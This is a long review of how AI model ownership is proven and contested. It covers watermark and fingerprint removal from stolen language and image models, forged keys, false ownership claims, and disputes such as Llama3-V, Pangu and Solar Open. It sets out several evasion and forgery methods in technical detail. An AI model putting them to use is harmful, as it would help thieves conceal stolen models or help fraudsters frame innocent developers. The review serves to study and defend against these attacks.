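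The token filter suppressed every memorised reply for three kinds of watermark on six stolen models. Voting suppressed 98% of replies for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain & Hash and 78% for ImF, whose replies read more like normal text. With the token filter, the ensemble was at least as accurate as its best member.

Ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the watermarks in these experiments, although Gloaguen and colleagues had found that it usually erased memorised replies. Both groups tested Instructional Fingerprinting but embedded the replies differently, so the models may have memorised them more firmly in one study than in the other.

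An ensemble of three models takes roughly three times the computation of one. The thief also needs access to other good models, which Nasery and colleagues had ruled out. The two helper models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which anyone can download, and some of the "stolen" models were older. The results are therefore weak evidence about a stolen model that is far better than any other the thief can get. With such a model, the filter could also remove correct answers that only the stolen model can give.

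### Removing evidence from pictures

Fernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning could hardly remove Stable Signature, their 48-bit watermark for image generators, without visibly damaging the images. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a better training loss avoids most of the damage. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to reproduce 4,000 ordinary, unwatermarked pictures. The earlier attempt had penalised only the average difference between pixels, which favours blurry pictures. Hu and colleagues added loss terms that reward realistic detail.

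More than 94% of the resulting pictures escaped detection at a threshold of 37 matching bits. With the generator's encoder, the attack took 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Without it, the attacker first has to search for a latent code that reproduces each training picture, which raised the time to about six days. An owner can withhold the encoder, since generating pictures from text doesn't require it, but six days of computing would do little to deter a determined thief.

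The attack may leave traces of the signature. Hu and colleagues report only that the average share of correct bits fell below 66%, while an unrelated picture would average 50%. If that average stayed well above 50%, an owner might still recover the signature by combining many pictures. They tested only 100 pictures and did not try combining them.

The owner of a model without a watermark can look for traces that the model naturally leaves in its pictures. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) tested 14 ways of using such traces to identify which of 12 face generators had made a picture. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2.5% of the brightness range. A white-box attacker had full access to the detection method, while a black-box attacker knew only the list of generators and computed these changes using a substitute classifier trained on their pictures. The table shows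 four of the methods.

| Trace | Correct without attack | White-box removal | Black-box removal | Removal by slight resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 49% |
| Statistics of coarse and fine detail | 95% | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Noise left after denoising | 67% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Deviation of pixel values from real photographs | 64% | 91% | 2% | 0% |

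Keeping the detection method secret protects the last two traces well and the first two poorly. But methods that use the last two identify the wrong generator for about a third of unaltered pictures. Across all 14 methods, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to defeat, and none was both accurate and robust. Making a picture look as if it came from a specific other generator was harder than removing the traces.

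The black-box figures somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. Yao and Juarez tried six step sizes for each picture and counted a success if any of them worked, but an attacker who can't see the detector's output wouldn't know which version to publish.

### When removal is always possible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark in a model's outputs strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without seriously lowering quality. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an output is a good response to its prompt, and to make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated, can reach any part of the space of good responses reasonably quickly.

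The attack makes one small change after another and rejects those that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from the good responses, and the starting point no longer matters. The attacker's changes don't depend on the secret key, so the final text is no more likely to match the key than any unmarked text:

$$\Pr(\text{final text flagged}) \le \alpha + \varepsilon$$

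Here $\alpha$ is the detector's false positive rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the final text still depends on the starting text. If both are 1%, the detector flags the final text at most 2% of the time. The final text can differ in meaning from the original, so an attacker who starts with an essay can end with a different one that would earn the same grade.

In experiments on three text watermarks, the attack lowered average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts, though this comparison left out texts that had kept their watermark.

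*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. After 100 to 1,000 rounds of changes, language models still correctly identified which of two starting texts an altered text came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human judges. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and only about 10% if the text also had to satisfy human reviewers.

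The removal rates are better evidence against the attack than the tracing test is, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every sign of its origin. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expected the attack to become easier as models improve. A thief running a service would also need a lot of computation, because every answer would need its own long series of changes and quality checks.

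### When removal ruins the model

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove a result in the opposite direction for a watermark in open weights. A bias in a model's last layer is a fixed number that the model adds to one token's logit. The owner adds a small random number to each of the $n$ biases, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and keeps the list $\Delta$ of these numbers as the key. If $w^*$ holds the original biases and $z$ the suspect's, the owner detects the watermark when

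$$(z - w^*)\cdot\Delta \;\ge\; \tau\,\varepsilon^2 n$$

where $\tau$ sets the threshold. The left side is about $\varepsilon^2 n$ for an unaltered copy. The owner can also estimate it from text alone by adding up the entries of $\Delta$ for the distinct tokens that appear.

The thief could remove the watermark by subtracting $\Delta$, but doesn't know $\Delta$. The watermark's length is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. A random change of length $L$ moves the biases only about $L/\sqrt{n}$ in the direction of $\Delta$, so removing the watermark with a random change takes a length of about $\varepsilon n$. That is $\sqrt{n}$ times the watermark's length, or about 220 times for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The exact theorem gives a somewhat smaller factor. If quality falls with distance from the original biases, such a large change ruins the model.

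In tests on OPT, an open-weight model, Christ and colleagues simulated watermark removal by adding more random noise to the biases. The detection rate fell to 50% only when the strongest noise had reduced the text's quality score to zero out of 100. A thief with a better method than random noise might remove the watermark with less damage to the text.

The proof assumes that the marked biases are the thief's best guess of the original ones, and that errors in every direction are equally likely. This assumption fails if the thief has an unmarked version of the model. It also fails for the many language models, including Llama, that originally have no biases in the last layer, because the thief can delete the ones the owner added. For detection from text, the proof also assumes that the thief changes only these biases and that the text is varied enough.

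The two theorems don't contradict each other because they assume attackers who know different things and change different things. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can recognise good text and edits the outputs, while Christ and colleagues' thief is uncertain about what the ideal model would write and edits the weights. Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility result as the reason they had to limit the thief's knowledge. Both results could apply to the same stolen model, since a thief could rewrite every answer until no watermark remained in the text while the weights still carried it.

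### How owners can respond

Nasery and colleagues recommend secret test queries that look like ordinary customers' questions and that the model answers without unusual certainty. They also advise claimants not to rely on exact matches, and to make each query independent of the rest, so that discovering one doesn't reveal others.

Owners also need many secret queries, because a thief can train the model to forget any that the owner reveals in a dispute. An owner with 1,024 queries who reveals 20 in each dispute could go through 51 disputes. However, Nasery and colleagues could discover some of the replies in Scalable Fingerprinting by counting which words the model used unusually often. A large supply of queries helps only if the replies don't share such a pattern.

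In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues keep part of the secret outside the model. A separate encoder, built from a secret key, scrambles a text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. A judge sends scrambled texts to the suspect model and accepts answers that are similar enough to the originals, using an error-correcting code to repair altered answers. Xiong and colleagues report that this identified all 12 language models they tested, despite more than ten kinds of attack. But the scrambled queries look like random characters, so a provider that refuses unnatural inputs might block them.

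Even an imperfect test can make theft less profitable if evading it makes the stolen model worse or more expensive to run. Hiding memorised replies often lowers a language model's accuracy by a few per cent, and using an ensemble roughly triples the computation for every answer. A thief might accept these drawbacks for a model far better than any free one, but has little reason to steal one that is only slightly better. This argument is much weaker for Stable Signature, because 14 minutes of fine-tuning removes the watermark from nearly all later pictures.

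## How can a false claim of ownership succeed, and what prevents it?

A thief who can't remove the owner's watermark may be able to dispute ownership by presenting a second watermark that the stolen model also appears to carry. A judge then sees two parties with equal evidence. Researchers call this an ambiguity attack. A dishonest claimant can also use an ownership test against an innocent developer by preparing evidence that independently trained models will match.

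### Forging a second key

In Uchida and colleagues' weight watermark, the owner trains the weights to fit a secret matrix, and each row of the matrix gives one bit of the message. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) showed that a forger can fit a new matrix to the weights without changing them.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the forger wants the first bit to be 0. A random row of (1, 0.5, −1) gives a sum of 1, which makes the bit 1. Reversing every sign in the row changes the sum to −1 and the bit to 0. The forger can repeat this for each wrong bit to get a key for any message, and the key still looks random.

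Fan and colleagues optimised the matrix instead, which moves the sums away from zero and makes the bits more durable. All 256 forged bits read correctly, even after the model was fine-tuned for a new task. The forgery took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the model's training time, and needed no training data.

Fan and colleagues also forged secret triggers for an image classifier by adding faint noise to ordinary pictures until the model gave the labels they wanted. After fine-tuning on a new task, the model still gave 28% of the forged labels and 25% of the real ones, so surviving fine-tuning does not show which set is genuine. They argue that forgery works in general because the model performs equally well whichever key someone presents, even a false one.

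### Tying the signature to performance

Their remedy is a secret input called a passport. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate signals by a factor $\gamma$. A passport layer computes this factor from the passport $P$ and the weights $W$ of the preceding layer:

$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P)$$

Here $*$ is convolution, the operation that the preceding layer applies to its ordinary input. A wrong passport produces wrong factors, and with one, accuracy on a ten-class task fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The signs of the factors also encode a signature.

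Ong and colleagues use such signs in GANs, but without a passport. The factors are ordinary weights, with no secret matrix for a forger to replace, so the forger has to change the signs to write a different message. When they flipped 10% of the signs at random, a small GAN's Fréchet distance from real pictures rose from 26 to 91. They expect an owner to query a suspect model with secret triggers first, then inspect its weights with the help of law enforcement. Embedding a new logo spoiled the old trigger response but left the signature intact.

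Flipping signs at random is a weak test, because a real forger would retrain the model afterwards. In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) retrained classifiers protected by passports. To help the scaling factors change sign, they put a small trainable network in front of them and trained it on at most 10% of the original data. On one classifier, 80% of the signs changed, while accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 88.2%. On a harder task with 256 classes, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.9%. Chen and colleagues did not attack a GAN, so it remains open whether Ong and colleagues' signature would resist a forger who retrains.

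Anyone who has the weights, including the thief, can read that signature, so it proves little unless it names the owner or the owner registered it earlier. Its resistance to removal is also in dispute. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) made it unreadable by adding redundant units to the model, but *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) reports recovering it.

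A customer who holds a genuine passport can also look for a very different one that produces the same signs and similar accuracy. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) describes an earlier defence that makes the signature a cryptographic hash of the passport. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A different passport gives a different hash, which doesn't match the signs in the model. With this defence, however, the owner can't choose the signature or hide it from anyone who has the passport. *CHIP* uses a special hash that lets the owner issue a different passport to each customer under one signature.

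Even with a hash, a thief can retrain the model to carry a second signature with its own valid passport. A judge then needs to know which signature came first to settle the ownership dispute.

### What a timestamp settles

In the dispute procedure of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the claimant's timestamped commitment dates from before the model's release. It covers the claimant's identity, the model, a set of $n$ queries $x_i$ and the expected answers $y_i$. The judge computes a score for both the claimant's model and the suspect:

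$$\text{score}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } y_i \text{ is a wrong answer}\big]$$

Only wrong answers count, because any good model gives the right ones. Both scores must exceed a threshold.

A timestamp on the owner's commitment defeats a claim based on a forged second watermark, because the thief needs the model to forge the watermark and can only do so later. But if the owner has not registered the model, a thief who registers it gets the earlier date. Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

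### Claiming a model before it exists

A dishonest claimant can avoid the problem of dates by preparing evidence before the victim has trained anything. The claimant trains a model $F_A$ and $m$ others for the same task, then perturbs each picture $\hat{x}$ so that all of them give the same wrong answer $y'$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; L(F_A(\hat{x}), y') + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F_j(\hat{x}), y')$$

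The loss $L$ is low when a model gives the answer $y'$. Each pixel may change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. If ten separately trained models make the same mistake on a picture, an eleventh is likely to make it too. The claimant registers the pictures, waits for someone else to train a model for the task, and accuses them of theft.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried this against six schemes, with 100 queries each. In the table, the innocent model has a different architecture from the claimant's and was trained on different images from the same dataset, CIFAR-10. The mixed threshold is the average score of known independent and copied models, and the strict one is the lowest score of a known copy.

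| Scheme | Evidence that an honest owner would register | Innocent model's score | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Unrelated pictures with random wrong labels | 94% | 29% | 48% |
| EWE | Pictures with an added pattern and one wrong label | 69% | 33% | 64% |
| Li | Pictures with a nearly invisible mark | 94% | 62% | 100% |
| DAWN | Queries that the service deliberately answered wrongly | 69% | 39% | 76% |
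| Lukas | Adversarial pictures meant to fool only copies | 94% | 58% | 87% |
| Dataset inference | Pictures from the owner's training data | 100% | 81% | 73% |

The false claim succeeded against every scheme at the mixed threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that only Li's scheme resisted it at the strict threshold, but in this comparison DAWN did too. Unlike the other schemes, dataset inference compares how confidently a model treats the owner's training data and other data. It can go wrong even without fraud, because an independent model can score 90% on an honest claimant's evidence.

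They also falsely claimed the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features, without knowing its design or training data. Its scores ranged from 68% to nearly 100% and exceeded both thresholds for all six schemes. Training the helper models took one and a half to three hours, and preparing the pictures then took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The claimant's own model can be less accurate than the victim's. At the mixed threshold, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86% accuracy. The claimant does need data similar to the victim's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer.

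### What carries over to generative models

All of these tests used image classifiers. The reasoning applies to any test in which the claimant chooses the queries and the judge counts matching answers, including tests that use secret triggers for language models and image generators. The success rates do not apply to those models, because a ten-class classifier has only nine possible wrong answers, whereas independent language models are very unlikely to agree on a long random reply.

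False claims are more likely to succeed when the replies are short. Independent models sometimes gave the expected letter to the multiple-choice prompts of Wu and colleagues, even though the owner was trying to avoid this. A dishonest claimant would look for prompts that produce more of these matches. With image generators, the claimant could register a prompt for a widely copied photograph that many models have memorised. The judge therefore has to measure how often unrelated models give the registered answer. Discarding correct answers isn't enough, because most requests for text or pictures have no single correct answer.

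Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal partly to prevent false claims. An independent model should fail their test because it never learned to unscramble text from the owner's secret encoder. But if the claimant's encoder scrambled the text only lightly, any capable language model might recover the original and pass, so a judge would have to check the encoder as well as the answers.

### Forged watermarks in pictures

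Some tests start from a picture rather than a model. Like Stable Signature, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes a picture to a model by counting matching bits. Requiring a high number of matching bits does not rule out deliberate forgery.

Forgers can target semantic watermarks, which a provider hides in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. A detector estimates that noise by running the denoising backwards. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller and colleagues forged such marks using one watermarked picture and an unrelated model. One attack alters the latent code of an ordinary photograph until running the denoising backwards gives nearly the same noise as for the watermarked picture. The other recovers the noise from the watermarked picture and uses it to generate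 a new picture from a different prompt.

A mark of this kind in a single picture therefore doesn't prove that the provider's model made the picture, and a forger could add one to a harmful picture to blame the provider. The mark is also poor evidence of who owns a model, because it comes from the software that draws the noise rather than from the weights. Stable Signature's mark does come from the weights, but someone who has the extractor could use its gradients to add the signature to any picture. The judge in an ownership dispute should therefore collect pictures directly from the suspect service rather than rely on those the claimant supplies.

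### Whom each remedy protects

| Remedy | Whom it protects | Whom or what the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before release | The first party to register, against later forgeries | The timestamp service |
| Keys generated by a fixed public procedure | Owners, against forged keys | The cryptography |
| Judge tests the queries on independent models | Innocent developers | The judge's choice of models |
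| Judge generates the queries | Innocent developers | The judge, who knows the secret queries and may need the owner's model |
| Targeted fingerprint | Innocent developers and owners | The registry and its checks |
| Record of training | Developers who did the training | The judge, who sees training data and intermediate models |

For the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, a fixed procedure could generate the secret matrix from the owner's name. A forger could then no longer reverse the signs of the matrix's rows. If the rules also required a particular 256-bit message, the matrix generated from a new name would have only a one in $2^{256}$ chance of extracting that message from a given model.

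Fixing only the answers does not prevent false claims when the claimant chooses the queries. DAWN uses a secret key to select each wrong label, but the claimant can compute the label first and then perturb the picture so that the model outputs it. For watermarks, a cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the rules leaves a similar gap, because the claimant can dishonestly choose the pictures before the steps that the proof covers. For fingerprints, the proof would have to cover the training of the whole model, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

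A judge could test the claimant's queries on several independent models and reject the claim if those models also appear stolen. A claimant might study the judge's models through repeated disputes, so the judge would have to limit the number of disputes or charge for them. This check also depends on timestamps, because without them the claimant can query the suspect model first and prepare pictures that fool only that model.

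If the judge generates the queries, the claimant cannot rig them. With a watermark, the judge must then be involved before every release, even though few models are ever disputed. With many fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute arises, because the queries depend only on the finished model.

Innocent developers could also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial perturbations. In one test, this lowered the score in a false claim from 94% to 32.5%, but that still exceeds the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi's scheme, so the developer might still lose. The training also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

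Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, try to make the fingerprint itself harder to abuse. Many older fingerprints only ask whether two models respond alike, so a claimant can register unusually easy pictures that every model classifies with confidence. In *FIT-Print*, the owner first registers a target, such as a logo of 256 black and white squares. The owner then perturbs pictures so that the model's responses reproduce the logo. In one version, each pair of pictures gives one bit:

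$$b_i = \mathrm{sign}\big(\cos(M(x_i + r_i),\, M(x_i)) - 0.92\big)$$

Here $M$ gives the model's output scores, $r_i$ is the perturbation, and the cosine is 1 when the two outputs are identical. The judge accepts up to 80 wrong bits out of 256. If an independent model's bits were coin flips, that model would pass about once in a billion tests. In experiments on image classifiers, the method recognised all 48 copies and gave no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models.

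The coin-flip calculation doesn't hold if the claimant chooses a logo with few negative bits. When the claimant leaves a picture unperturbed, any model that always gives the same output for the same input produces two identical outputs, so the bit is positive. A logo with at most 80 negative bits would therefore match every such model. Shao and colleagues tested a different attack, in which a dishonest claimant used extra models to compute the perturbations. A registry could prevent the logo attack by generating a balanced target itself.

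Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their method resists false claims and that the registry it relies on does not exist yet. They applied the method to two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but don't know whether it can work for diffusion models, whose outputs involve randomness.

A record of training is evidence that does not depend on queries to the model. In proof-of-learning, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Jia and colleagues, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used to train each version into the next. A judge can then repeat the steps and check that they lead to the final weights. This supports a claim to have trained one exact model, but it does not show that a slightly altered copy came from that model. The method was also designed only to make forging a record take at least as much work as honest training, and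 a later attack produced valid records with less work.

An innocent developer could use such a record in their defence to show how training produced the disputed model from random starting weights. The judge would still have to consider whether the developer had forged the record.

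## What has decided ownership disputes in public and in law?

In June 2024 the developers of Llama3-V, an open-weight model, apologised after the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB showed that Llama3-V behaved like a copy of OpenBMB's model. In January 2026 the Korean company Upstage answered a similar accusation with its training records, and the accuser apologised. An accusation against Huawei in July 2025 ended without agreement. None of these disputes appears to have reached a court, and the few court decisions on copied AI models come mostly from China.

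### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

China Daily reported that two Stanford students, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a University of Southern California graduate, Mustafa Aljadery, announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, on May 29, 2024. Soon afterwards, in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused them of copying OpenBMB's model. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, apart from variable names, and Llama3-V used special tokens that OpenBMB had only just defined. The developers replied that they had taken the token list from an older OpenBMB model, but that model's list was different. This evidence suggested that the code was copied, but it does not prove that anyone copied the weights.

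OpenBMB then examined the weights and found that, after renaming the parameters, it could run Llama3-V with its own code. It also tested an unannounced ability of its own model, which was reading characters that Chinese scribes wrote on bamboo slips more than 2,200 years ago. The team had trained the model to do this on scans that it had labelled itself and not published. On 1,000 images of these characters, Llama3-V and OpenBMB's model gave the same answer 87% of the time. No other pair of the models OpenBMB tested gave a single matching answer.

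The mistakes are even better evidence. Llama3-V was wrong on 236 images and OpenBMB's model on 194, and both were wrong on 182. If the errors were independent, only about 46 would overlap. Any two models that can read these characters would share more errors than that, because some characters are harder than others. But both models were right on 752 images, so about 118 of their 870 matching answers must have been identical wrong answers. Adding noise to the weights of OpenBMB's model produced nearly the same results as Llama3-V, which suggests that Llama3-V was a slightly altered copy.

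Garg and Sharma apologised on June 3, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024) reports that they acknowledged a "very similar" architecture and said that Aljadery, whom they could no longer reach, had written the code. A similar architecture would not explain the model's ability to read the bamboo slips, because an architecture cannot read anything without trained weights. This unpublished ability worked like an unplanned secret trigger. Few owners will have a model with such an ability, and it loses much of its value as evidence once the owner reveals it.

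### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. On July 4 an anonymous author called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) describes two pieces of evidence, a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters and the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which was still in Huawei's code.

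Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first of its size built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. ETO's newsletter *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a report that a former employee also claimed Huawei had reused parts of Qwen. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

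The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which Huawei did not deny, but a developer can run its own weights on someone else's code. The correlation is harder to interpret because a test that compares distributions uses summaries of the weights, such as how widely they spread in each layer, and these can follow a similar curve in unrelated models. If the spread in four layers were 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 3, 4 and 5 in another, the correlation would be 0.98 even if the models had no weights in common. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore strong evidence only if unrelated models score much lower.

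Because both companies had published their weights, an investigator could have run a better test by pairing the hidden units of the two models, as in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Huawei could also have released intermediate versions from training. Neither seems to have happened in a form that both sides accepted. The more serious accusation was that Huawei had misrepresented how it made the model. Permission was a minor issue, since Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows reuse if the notices stay in place.

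### Solar Open and the normalisation layers

Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government project that required each team to train its model from scratch. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. His main evidence was the similarity between the two models' normalisation layers. Each layer holds one scaling factor $\gamma$ for each number in the hidden state. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the similarity as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original figure as 0.99.

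Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The trouble is that training usually starts every scaling factor at 1, and most of them remain positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction whatever their patterns. If the factors in two models vary independently, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the cosine similarity is still about

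$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2/\mu_a^2)(1+\sigma_b^2/\mu_b^2)}}$$

With standard deviations a quarter as large as the means, this comes to 0.94. With standard deviations a tenth as large, it is 0.99.

Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's mean before comparing. The lists (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5. When Sionic AI repeated its analysis this way, the average correlation between Solar and GLM was 0.01. Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with both models in the most similar layers and a correlation of about 0.02. INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM, scored almost exactly 1 on both measures. Comparing Solar's layers with non-matching layers of GLM gave an average cosine similarity of 0.94, almost as high as the 0.95 for matching layers.

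Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion but rightly did not treat the low correlation as proof of independence, because reordering the hidden units of a stolen model could also bring this correlation close to zero.

Meanwhile, on January 2, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, had presented training logs and intermediate versions of the model to about 70 officials and industry representatives, with about 2,000 people watching online. According to Digital Today, he also said that only 41% of Solar's vocabulary appeared in the other model's, compared with more than 70% for related vocabularies. Upstage corrected a licence notice for some open-source code it had used. Kim's weakest argument was that the normalisation layers make up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% must be completely different, which doesn't follow because the size of those layers is not evidence of whether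 the rest matches.

Ko apologised on January 3, explaining that he had gone public before completing further checks because the model mattered to the whole country. The training records probably counted for more than any similarity score, since a developer who had started from GLM would have had to fake the records of the early stages. A public briefing is still a weaker check than rerunning some of the training steps, which a judge could do with a full record. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* reports that the industry then called for a proper verification system.

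### Accusations later in 2026

Later accusations in 2026 concerned distillation and came with less public evidence. In July, Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

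In September, the Chinese robotics start-up JoyIn also accused an American company, OpenAI, of distilling its model Aether and imitating its website's design for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reports that JoyIn said it had begun the process of filing a lawsuit.

### Is there copyright in weights?

US copyright requires a human author. People choose a model's data, design and training settings, but the training process determines the individual weights. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), weights are therefore unlikely to be copyrightable, and they are unlikely to be patentable either because they are bare numbers. Copyright may still protect the code, configuration files and documentation. Federal courts in Washington have upheld the human-authorship rule for works made solely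 by machines, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear challenges, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A model's owner could still argue that weights involve more human choice than those works did.

British law gives special protection to some computer-generated works, which might give an owner another argument. But AIMultiple reports that the government proposed in March 2026 to abolish it.

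European courts have considered model weights mainly in disputes over whether they infringe other people's copyright. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London rejected Getty's secondary infringement claim over the weights of Stable Diffusion. In a case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court held that storing weights containing features of protected works was itself a reproduction under German law. Neither ruling establishes that the developer owns a copyright in the weights.

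Copyright is even less useful against distillation. *License to Distill*, an analysis on the website of the investment firm Variant, notes that a distiller copies only the model's outputs and never sees the weights. Under US law, purely machine-made outputs have no copyright, and Anthropic's terms assign any rights in them to the customer.

### The Douyin ruling

The clearest court victory for a model's owner so far was won on grounds of unfair competition. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Fifty days later Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its app B612. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of its model, and asked for more than five million yuan.

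The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on March 31, 2025, upholding a lower court's decision. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that Yiruike's model was highly similar to Douyin's in architecture and in the data of its convolutional layers, and that Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The Supreme People's Court's summary, in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, says the judges also considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model and had proof of independent development. They found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly.

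The court held that Douyin had a competitive interest in the model's structure and parameters because it had paid artists to draw training examples and had invested in training. Yiruike had avoided these costs and then competed for the same users. According to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025), this was the first such ruling in China. The court did not treat the model as a copyrighted work.

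An owner who relies on this decision must still prove that the suspect used the owner's model. Distillation would be a harder case, because the student model has different weights and its developer has paid to train it. The reasoning about avoided costs might apply to distillation, but the comparison of layers would not.

### Trade secrets

Model weights can be trade secrets if a company keeps them on its own servers, but not if anyone can download them. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, illustrates this with a dispute over speech recordings. A Beijing appeal court refused to treat the recordings as secret because their owner had shown the public where to download them. It still ruled that a competitor had engaged in unfair competition by offering 200 hours of the recordings on its own site without respecting the open-source terms.

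The most useful Chinese case for model owners is a Supreme People's Court decision of December 25, 2025. A company had spent 17 months developing software that recognises what a fingertip is pointing at. Its former technology chief founded a rival, which supplied an equivalent function in less than two months. The first company claimed its training code and nearly a million labelled images as trade secrets. After it showed that the rival had access to them and that the two products worked alike, the court required the rival to prove independent development. The rival said it had started from open-source code, but it could not document its training or the source of its data, and it lost the case.

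US claimants have had more difficulty. In 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint, as reported in Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees, and the case never reached a comparison of models. AI companies are still turning to such suits, partly because other legal protection for AI is limited, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

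Distillation fits trade-secret law poorly because the provider sells the model's answers to its customers. US law also generally allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully. A provider would probably have to argue that using false accounts was an improper way to obtain the model's abilities.

### Contracts and licences

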